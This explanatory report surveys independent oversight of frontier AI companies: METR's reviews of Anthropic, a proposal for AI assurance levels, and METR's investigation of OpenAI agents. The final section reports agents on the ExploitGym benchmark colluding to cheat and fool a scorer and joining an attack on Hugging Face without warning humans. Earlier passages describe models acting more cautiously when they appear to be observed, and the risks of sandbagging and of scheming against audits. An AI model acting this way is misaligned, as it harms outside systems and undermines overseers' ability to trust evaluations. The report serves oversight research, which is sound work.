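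METR was much more critical in May. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could speed up AI research to a dangerous degree long before it fully automated the work. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the company's evidence.

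METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because by then it had tested the model itself and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. The lack of such reports was reasonable evidence because the model was on public sale and many people had been trying for months to get the most out of it. For a model that only Anthropic's staff can use, a lack of public reports would be very weak evidence, and METR would have to rely much more on what the company showed it.

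The August risk report received two reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked their review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions during Anthropic's check. The other review, on automated research, was based on a much deeper investigation.

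### Cotra's argument for publishing the evidence

Reviews like these start from what a company has chosen to claim. Cotra thinks this is the wrong place to start, at least for now. Her argument has five steps.

1. The industry will probably need shared technical standards.

2. Nobody can sensibly discuss such standards without a common understanding of how large the risk is today, what companies are doing about it and how well their efforts work.

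3. The companies' public claims do not provide this understanding. They are too general for anyone to confirm or refute, and no company's claims cover all the important questions.

4. Investigators should therefore produce evidence before they offer to verify anything. They should work as scientists do, by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them. This is different from checking a "safety case", a company's structured argument that its system is safe.

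5. They should publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that readers can reach their own conclusions. Cotra calls this evidence transparency.

Publishing the evidence would help companies learn from each other. Swapping detailed information in private is legally and socially awkward for rivals, and their published reports rarely contain enough detail for anyone to copy a safety method and test whether it works. Publication would also let scientists outside the industry examine the evidence. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from developing AI quickly. Finally, it would expose bad evaluators, because readers can't tell from a verdict alone whether an evaluator worked hard or went easy on the company.

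Cotra accepts that readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, and that companies will insist on some redactions. She and her co-investigators published their methods for the Hugging Face investigation, but not their code or prompts. Even so, she thinks a careful reader can interpret that incident about as well as she can.

She somewhat overstates how vague the companies' claims are. METR caught Anthropic miscounting a survey answer, which was possible only because Anthropic had claimed something definite. But that was a small error in a supporting detail. The most important claim, that the risk is "very low", has no agreed unit or method of measurement, and she is right that there is little to verify in claims like this.

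Even a single published number can help outsiders make estimates and check each other's work. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his modelling, which they could do because they had the same number. If he had used private data and published only "more than double", other people could not have checked his estimate.

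### Reasons to publish less

Companies do not want to share their methods with competitors, and their objection is about safety as well as commercial interests. If Anthropic explained exactly how AI speeds up its research, other developers could do the same, and everyone would have less time to make the next models safe. Cotra wants companies to copy each other's safety methods, but they would also copy methods for speeding up research. The objection hardly applies to publishing, say, an alignment technique that failed, since it would do no harm if every competitor avoided the same mistake.

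Security is a better reason for holding back details about monitoring. A precise description of what a monitor misses would help attackers, and perhaps also a later model that found it. An evaluator can often avoid this by waiting to publish until the company has fixed the problem. The evaluator's own files are harder to protect. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers who probed its systems in May tried and failed to reach its internal data through an access point it had accidentally exposed.

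A company that has to publish whatever it finds may decide not to look for risks. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* lists this among the drawbacks METR has acknowledged. One answer is to disclose in tiers, with the most sensitive findings going only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Another is to let an outside assessor choose the questions, so that the company cannot avoid a finding by declining to investigate, although it can still refuse the assessor access.

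The remaining difficulty is that most people cannot use raw evidence. A minister or an insurer will not read a long technical report and judge for themselves whether agents could evade a monitor. They need a verdict and some idea of how far to trust it. AI Assurance Levels, a four-step scale for grading audits, are an attempt to provide this. Cotra objects to verdicts published without their evidence, not to verdicts themselves. An evaluator can provide both the verdict and the evidence, as METR did in its May review when it told readers that the risk was very low and that Anthropic had not shown this.

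### METR's October proposal

In October 2026 METR put forward its own proposal, with the stated aim of keeping the public better informed about the risk of losing control of AI. To do this, an evaluator only has to report accurately what it examined and found. Vouching honestly for a company's safety would be harder, because the evaluator would have to check everything that could plausibly go seriously wrong. A company should therefore not advertise an assessment under METR's proposal as a pass.

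Under METR's approach to risk assessment, published on 14 October, METR may disclose whether a company used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. In the spring pilot, METR had mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant. The new rule does not make any more evidence public, but it lets readers find out how much a conclusion depends on evidence they cannot see.

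### How much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

Three weeks later METR published an assessment under this rule. It investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of the change was due to AI. The answer matters for loss of control because a company that uses AI to build better AI could reach dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark results, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use. METR used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly to analyse the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding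 Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

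Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

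All of this applies to "well-specified" tasks, which a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Chan and Huamani (2026) also report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, as METR understood it, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, so future assessments may be less precise.

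The figure of two matters because Anthropic uses it in its safety framework, the policy that sets out what it will do at each level of risk. The framework's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

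Nobody can measure research progress finely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, a comparison it could make only because it had read the non-public version too.

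Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic had written in a filing for its stock market listing that it might cross it imminently. Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her reading is natural if the true figure is about two. But the published data do not settle the matter, because METR's confidence interval starts at 1.5 and its baseline was the average pace over a period, which may not be the "fastest sustained rate" that Anthropic's policy specifies.

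Cotra also used the published figures to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher. Capabilities grow partly because companies use more training compute and partly because researchers find better methods. If each had contributed half of the old rate of progress, and compute kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate to double. Cotra allowed for a range of two to three times as fast.

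Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. She assumed that the two matter equally, using a simple economic model in which the speed-up in methods is the square root of the speed-up in labour. A two- to threefold speed-up in methods would then need four to nine times as much labour. Keeping up that pace takes still more because the easy discoveries come first, so she estimated about ten times as much labour, a very uncertain figure.

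Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about twelve times as productive, which is close to the calculated figure. But METR warned in May that well-calibrated answers to questions like this are hard to get, so the agreement is weak evidence. Readers who doubt that labour and computing power matter equally can recalculate with their own numbers. Cotra wants publication to allow this kind of scrutiny.

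### What Anthropic redacted and Parliament's request

Redactions can prevent the public from scrutinizing the most important evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid.

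The terms of METR's work have changed several times within a year, and not always in the direction of more openness.

| METR's work | What the company could do | What readers learned about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Leave silently, or remove or anonymise non-public details | METR mentioned only those it judged highly relevant |
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October 2026 | Block the review or redact any part of it | Anthropic made none |
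| Research-speed assessment, 5 November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the best evidence |

In November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The terms it had announced on 15 October for METR's embedded team limit redactions to narrow categories. If the October terms apply next time, METR may be able to publish more.

Readers can currently examine the 1.9 estimate and some of its weaknesses, but they have to take the 80% figure on trust because, according to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. They also cannot judge the disagreements that METR acknowledged within its team. Still, because of METR's disclosure, people know that there is withheld material they can ask for.

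Anthropic did not immediately comment when Chan and Huamani asked about the assessment. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to the company for the full, unredacted report. White (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the full report, because the redacted information was commercially very sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it "a trade-off" that Anthropic was still assessing.

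Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

His request answers White's objection, since other developers would learn nothing from a copy that stayed with the committee. Anthropic might reply that committees sometimes leak. The MPs would also need expert help to understand the evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were still very uncertain about what it meant.

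## Auditing a company and keeping the findings current

Anthropic withheld most of METR's best evidence from the public because other developers could have used it. Investors can't see a company's private accounts either, so they rely on an auditor who reads the accounts and publishes an opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. It defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous check by an outsider with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the company's safety and security claims and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards.

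A company could easily satisfy an auditor who only verified claims by making weak ones. For example, it could claim only that it had thought about safety before a release, which would probably be true.

The proposal has more than 40 authors, who do not necessarily endorse all of it. Some work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could get more business if companies adopted the proposal.

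### The steps of an audit

1. Fix the scope. The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, which includes misalignment and loss of control; failures of information security, such as the theft of a model; and harms that emerge as people use AI, such as emotional dependence. An audit may cover fewer, but its report has to state what the auditor left out and why.

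2. Choose the level of assurance, meaning how confident the auditor needs to be. A high level is not a good mark for the company. An auditor could conclude with great confidence that its safeguards are poor.

3. Obtain access. Auditors might use monitored laptops or work at the company's offices, and only a few of them might see the most sensitive material. The company should not be able to watch the tests. If it refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should hold the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

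4. Test the claims and practices. The auditor chooses the methods and can widen the inquiry if something worrying turns up. It can also write down its questions, measures and criteria for success in advance, so that it cannot adjust them to fit the results.

5. Let the company correct the facts. At set points, the company can point out errors, supply missing evidence and respond to draft conclusions. The auditor records these responses, and an arbitrator settles disputes that the two sides cannot.

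6. Report. The report gives the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company's board gets the full version. The public gets a summary, and the auditor attests that it is fair.

7. Keep monitoring, and withdraw any finding that no longer holds.

An audit should cover the whole company, as METR's entity-based assessments do, because checks on separate parts can mislead. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window may still do harm once someone connects it to a chain of tools. A company can also protect its public service well but leave its model files exposed, and a thief could then run the models without the service's safeguards.

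The procedure would let companies fix problems before the auditor publishes. This makes their systems safer sooner, but the public might then read a clean report about a company that had made serious mistakes a month earlier. The auditor could avoid this by reporting both what it found and what the company fixed.

### What each assurance level means

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust.

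| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Access | Time | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Most of what the company says about itself | Queries to several versions of a model, including its written reasoning; a little internal information about that system | A few weeks to a few months | There are no glaring problems in the system examined |
| AAL-2, moderate | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | A partial view of the models' workings; samples of logs and training data; computing records; safety documents; interviews across departments | Months at least | The company's practice matches its claims in the areas examined |
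| AAL-3, high | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Full access to every model; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Several years, with continuous monitoring | There are very probably no major hidden training runs or false statements |
| AAL-4, very high | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Continuous | The company's claims hold even if it is trying hard to cheat |

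Suppose a company says its new model cannot help with serious cyberattacks and that it tested the model properly before release. An AAL-1 auditor might test the model for three weeks and report no evidence that it could reliably assist with novel attacks. The auditor would be trusting the company to have supplied the same model it sells.

An AAL-2 auditor would check this by comparing statistical signatures of the two models. It would also repeat some of the company's tests, read the records of the release decision and interview the people involved. These checks should catch carelessness or a company that published only its best results, but would probably miss a model the company kept secret.

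To find a secret model, an AAL-3 auditor would account for the company's computing power. Training a large model takes a lot of it, so a hidden training run should leave a gap in the accounts. An AAL-4 auditor would also allow for forged accounts by checking the chips themselves, and even destroying a few to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think that such audits may eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

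They count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's later investigation of research speed at Anthropic was long enough for AAL-2 and included staff interviews, but it covered a single question, so it was not an AAL-2 audit of the company.

### Why the authors would start with AAL-1 and AAL-2

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. These might be the companies that, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. They reason that more capable systems can do more damage, which justifies doing more to reduce uncertainty about them.

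The paper estimates, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. The largest AI companies could easily afford any level, so the choice depends more on what auditors know how to do. AAL-1 audits were already possible in January 2026, and the paper projected that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

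AAL-1 is a weak minimum. The paper acknowledges that some other professions would not call it an audit, because the auditor relies so heavily on the company's word. It also recommends setting the level mainly by how capable a company's models are. A reckless company six months behind the leaders would therefore get the lighter check, even though its word might be the least trustworthy. The paper does say that a higher level may be appropriate where a company has strong incentives to cut corners, but it leaves others to decide when.

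### What makes AAL-3 and AAL-4 so difficult

At the higher levels, an auditor has to know that it has seen everything important. This is very hard to establish, because an employee could carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick or switch off a safeguard in a few seconds. Rewards for whistleblowers would help. So would "proof of training", a group of techniques, still at the research stage, for showing what a company used its computing power for.

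The evidence that would convince a sceptic is often the evidence that a company most needs to protect. In principle, a company could use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to prove a statement about its system without revealing anything else, but current methods need too much computation to be practical at this scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software called PySyft, which lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. So far they have used it only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

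The third difficulty is that the auditor has to maintain this confidence continuously, although a company can change some of its safeguards almost instantly.

The authors guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Embedded evaluators such as METR's team at Anthropic would help with AAL-3, since they can monitor a company without any new technology. METR also meets the requirement that someone other than the company pay. But AAL-3 auditors can examine anything they choose, whereas Anthropic has offered METR only roughly the access its own risk assessors have.

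### When a finding should expire

A company might give its model a new tool a few days after an audit ends. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They therefore propose that outsiders continuously monitor whether the facts behind each finding still hold.

Each finding would come with validity conditions, such as the version of the model, its safety settings and how people access it. The auditor would also specify which changes would require a new review. Suppose the auditor finds that a company's coding agents cannot slip malicious code past the monitoring system. The finding might apply only to one version of the agents, with no internet access and a monitor that can read their reasoning. If the company then connected the agents to the internet, the finding would lapse until the auditor had reviewed the change. It could also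 expire on a fixed date, in case the company had made changes without telling anyone.

Auditors would check different parts of the company at different intervals. Its management, safety culture and security change slowly, so a thorough assessment once or twice a year may be enough. A training run, a release or a serious incident would each trigger a separate review. Automated systems would monitor what can change from day to day, such as a model's settings and its responses to customers' software.

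A simple automated check is to send a model the same questions every day and look for changes in the pattern of its answers. If the pattern shifts, the company has probably changed the model. The check doesn't show whether the change is dangerous, and outsiders can't run it on a model used only inside the company unless the company lets them. Researchers also know little about whether it can reliably detect other changes, such as new safety filters or instructions. But it would be useful even during an audit, since companies have sometimes updated a model during an evaluation and made the results obsolete.

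Expiry dates on audit findings would also make it harder for a company to quietly stop being audited. At present, it can invite an auditor once and quote a favourable report for years. With an expiry date, it would have to invite the auditor back or admit that it no longer had a valid audit. One proposal is a public website showing each company's auditor and latest conclusions, which would make a lapse easy to see. A lapse would do little harm to the company, though, unless its customers, insurers or regulators cared.

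The hardest part is deciding which changes should cancel a finding. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be to count, but AI auditors have not agreed on any. If every small adjustment cancelled a finding, people would soon ignore the cancellations. But if only a major new model cancelled findings, a company could give its existing agents far more freedom without triggering a review.

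### Google's seven weeks

Google's releases in autumn 2026 show how quickly findings can go out of date. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, selected users had Gemini 4 Carbon by 28 October, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen followed on 12 November. Gemini 4 Neon came out on 18 November, and Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) noted that it was Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

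Suppose an auditor examined Google's models at AAL-1 and needed three weeks for each audit. The table shows how much of the 49 days from Argon to Neon the auditor would have covered under four hypothetical schedules. A day counts as covered if the auditor had already finished examining Google's newest model.

| Schedule | Models examined | Days covered out of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly, starting on 1 January | None | 0 |
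| Quarterly, starting on 1 October | Argon | 6 |
| After each release, starting the same day | All four | 7 |
| Before each release, starting three weeks ahead | All four | 49 |

The quarterly auditor would have finished with Argon on 22 October, six days before Carbon replaced it as the newest model. If the auditor had started two days earlier, it would have missed Argon as well.

In the third row, an auditor who began work on the day of each release would have examined every model but covered only one day more than the quarterly auditor. The auditor would have finished with Carbon on 18 November, just as Neon came out. Cutting each audit to one week would have raised the total to 29 days, but the auditor would have found less. Event-triggered audits work much better if the trigger comes before the release, but the company must then hand over the model early and wait for the result.

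The table understates the value of a yearly audit because it counts only models. If an auditor had checked in January how Google decides whether a model is safe to release, and Google had followed the same process all year, that finding would have applied to all four models. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so one that began with Argon would probably still have been under way when Neon appeared. A sensible plan would combine a slow, thorough audit of the company with quick checks on each model.

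A company may also release a model in stages. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that Google first gave Argon to a very limited group of testers who focused on defending against cyberattacks. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (Google, 2026) announced that paying subscribers could use it. Even if the model had not changed, many more people could now misuse it. About five weeks later, Neon replaced Argon in the app, according to *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026), so an audit of Argon no longer described what those subscribers were using.

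The same model can produce different results at different settings. On a test of visual reasoning, Artificial Analysis gave Neon 33.4% at "high" effort and 28.0% at "xhigh", the next setting up. An auditor therefore has to state which setting it tested.

Giving every release the same review would also be wasteful. Neon scored only one point higher than Carbon on Artificial Analysis' main index. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Hydrogen as a "daily driver" for agents' routine work. Auditors need a rule for when a new model is so similar to an old one that a brief check is enough. They could start from the criteria for "similarly safe" models in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

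### Too few auditors

Four AAL-1 audits would have cost Google between $1.2 million and $2.4 million by the paper's estimate, an amount it could easily pay. Finding enough auditors would have been harder. They would have had to examine two models at once from 22 October to 12 November to finish each audit before the model's release, and other companies would need auditors too.

By one estimate, only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI at the start of 2026. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team. If a role has no counterpart among the auditors, he says, they cannot audit that part of the work.

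Brundage told Fortune that existing accounting, assurance and testing firms, or new companies, could audit AI. He and his co-authors also suggest training academics and automating more of the work. They point to product safety, where strong demand has produced testing laboratories for thousands of kinds of goods. This is a fair argument that the shortage of auditors can end, but those laboratories had decades to grow, and AI systems, unlike products such as kettles, can change after they pass a test.

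### Box-ticking and gaming

The Boeing 737 MAX passed through one of the world's most respected safety systems. By then the US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. Of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator, 39% felt undue pressure from management and 29% feared the consequences of reporting a safety concern. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors who lack the expertise to check a company's work risk becoming rubber stamps.

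AI auditors could be in the same position if they mostly check whether the right documents exist. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. In his view, auditors mainly need access to people.

In reply, the paper argues that the goals of an audit should stay fixed while the methods change as AI does. It recommends that auditors use their judgement and attack systems in unexpected ways, like the hackers companies hire to test their security. A body that audits the auditors would discourage lazy work. The paper acknowledges that too much flexibility could let companies shop around for a lenient auditor. Financial auditing has not found the right balance either. The PCAOB's inspectors have repeatedly criticised audit firms for following procedures at the expense of looking for deeper problems.

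A company can also learn to do well on the auditor's measures without becoming safer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. If a company trains its model on questions like the auditor's, the model may answer those questions safely but still give dangerous answers to others.

To prevent this, the proposal is for auditors to keep some tests secret and for companies to promise not to look at them or train on them. Auditors could also plant distinctive text in their tests to help detect later whether a model had learned from them. In early 2026, however, companies often refused to guarantee that they would not train on evaluation data.

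Cotra wants outsiders to be able to check the auditor's work, but secret tests make that harder. Under the audit proposal, other auditors with the same access could repeat most of the steps, except for techniques unique to one auditor. An auditor could also publish each test after it stops using it, so that outsiders could judge the quality of past audits, though not the current one.

### Models that recognise a test

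Some of the gaming may come from the model itself. In August 2026, Transluce reported an experiment that gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically when the requests appeared to come from employees of an AI company.

This suggests that embedded evaluators could see slightly better behaviour than the public does, because they may seem to a model much like the company's employees. It does not show that the models were hiding anything dangerous.

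Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that this was no longer visible in newer ones. He added that the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

Chiodo suggests sampling what a model does when it does not think anyone is watching. Steinhardt objects that random samples do not help people anticipate new problems. Both are right, since samples of real use can show whether a model behaves differently outside tests, but only a test can show how it would respond to a situation that has not yet arisen. An auditor could use both, and treat any large difference between the model's behavior in tests and in real use as a warning.

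Brundage and colleagues want auditors to make tests resemble real use and to check that the model they test is the one the company runs. At AAL-2, auditors would also look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). These measures should help, but none can yet rule out that a model is behaving well because it has recognised the audit.

The limitation applies even at AAL-4, where an auditor might prove exactly which model was running on every chip and still be wrong about how it would behave. The paper's list of what AAL-4 could miss includes unknown methods of evasion and flaws in cryptography, but not this possibility. Elsewhere the paper says that auditors will eventually need ways to rule out sophisticated deception by machines as well as people. In January it said AI systems were at least a few months away from being able to scheme in a very sophisticated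 way to undermine an audit, and a few months have passed since then.

### Auditing without settled standards

Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules, but AI auditors have no comparable rules to use. In September, Krywko reported that there was still no standard for what a rigorous AI audit should involve. There is also no accepted standard for how safe a company has to be. Existing laws mostly require a company to have a safety policy but specify little about what it should contain.

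Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors can start with the company's own policies, existing laws and good industry practice, and that experts can fill in the gaps. But a weak company policy is easier to follow than a strict one, so two companies could both pass their audits even though one had promised far more than the other. Good industry practice is a better benchmark, but if every company neglects the same danger, an auditor who compares them may not notice.

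For reasons like these, Cotra thinks it is too early to concentrate on verification. But even without agreement on how much risk is acceptable, an auditor can already check facts such as whether a company tested the model it released, whether it reported the bad results along with the good ones, and whether anyone overruled the safety team.

Even these modest findings need careful wording. People often assume that a clean financial audit means there was no fraud, but the auditor promises only reasonable assurance. An AI company could benefit from the same confusion if it advertised an AAL-1 audit without explaining that the auditor had relied mostly on the company's own statements. Stating the level on every report would help only readers who know what the levels mean, so the summary should also say in plain language what the auditor did not check.

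## Investigating a serious incident

Auditors look for weaknesses before anything goes wrong, but once agents have done damage, outsiders need to know what happened, why, and whether the company's fix will prevent a recurrence. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 28 July METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents, and the next day it agreed terms with OpenAI for investigating this one.

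### The steps METR proposed

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them in depth. Its proposal amounts to six steps, most of which need more access than the step before.

1. Log incidents. The company keeps a record of cases in which agents clearly went against what their developers or users intended. This requires monitoring that notices such cases and staff who write them down even when nobody was hurt.

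2. Select the gravest. Only the most serious cases get a deep investigation. Outsiders need to see the log, or the company could pick a mild case and leave a worse one alone.

3. Establish what happened. Investigators find out which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. They also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. For this they need complete transcripts (the records of each agent's actions and reasoning), interviews with staff, and the ability to run every model involved in similar situations.

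4. Find the cause in training or deployment. Perhaps a particular training run rewarded the behaviour. Investigators need to search the training data with AI classifiers to count how often similar incidents occurred there. For a more thorough answer they need ablation tests, in which someone retrains the model without the suspect data to see whether the behaviour goes away.

5. Test the planned remedy. Investigators need the company's plans and, ideally, the repaired model, which they can put in situations like the original one.

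6. Publish. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests narrower early ones that give the public the basic facts sooner.

A company could easily skip from the third step to the fifth. Closing the hole that its agents used will stop that attack, but the agents may be just as ready to look for another. Ablation is the best way to find out what made them ready, but also the most expensive. Retraining a frontier model from the beginning would be so expensive that investigators would probably have to repeat only a late stage of training or use a smaller model, which might not misbehave in the same way.

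Investigators also have to allow for innocent explanations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action does not prove misalignment, and that researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign reasons for it. To tell the difference, *Model Incrimination* proposes that researchers first read the model's reasoning to form hypotheses about why it acted as it did, then change its situation and see whether its behaviour changes as each hypothesis predicts. Because nobody can look up the true reason, the standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments.

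### Three investigators and six days

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days on its premises. They started with about 80 transcripts, asked for more, and received the full record of the agents' message board late on the second day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August, bringing the total to six days.

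By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They had also spoken to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

The two sides had agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
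3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones in METR's proposal. OpenAI requested the seventh, which gave it a chance to share the blame with whoever designed the test. The question was still worth asking because the test mattered a good deal.

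### What the investigators found

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Its creators estimate that about 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat and came across traces of other agents. On 8 July one of them started the message board that the rest later used.

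About 1,200 agents had taken part in the board's discussions by 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden data without breaking in. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, so they put much of their joint effort into finding a way to fool it. As far as METR understands, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have cheated successfully with what they already had.

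About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face on 11 July, hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined quickly. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but went ahead to help the group. The investigators found between three and six agents that briefly considered warning a human, and none that did.

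About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale to the public. So OpenAI cannot attribute the whole incident to an unusual experimental model, although that model caused most of the damage.

The investigators inferred the motive from what the agents wrote to themselves and to each other. Early accounts, including The Decoder's, described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The motive affects the remedy, because a company that thought its agents were after the answers might just hide them better.

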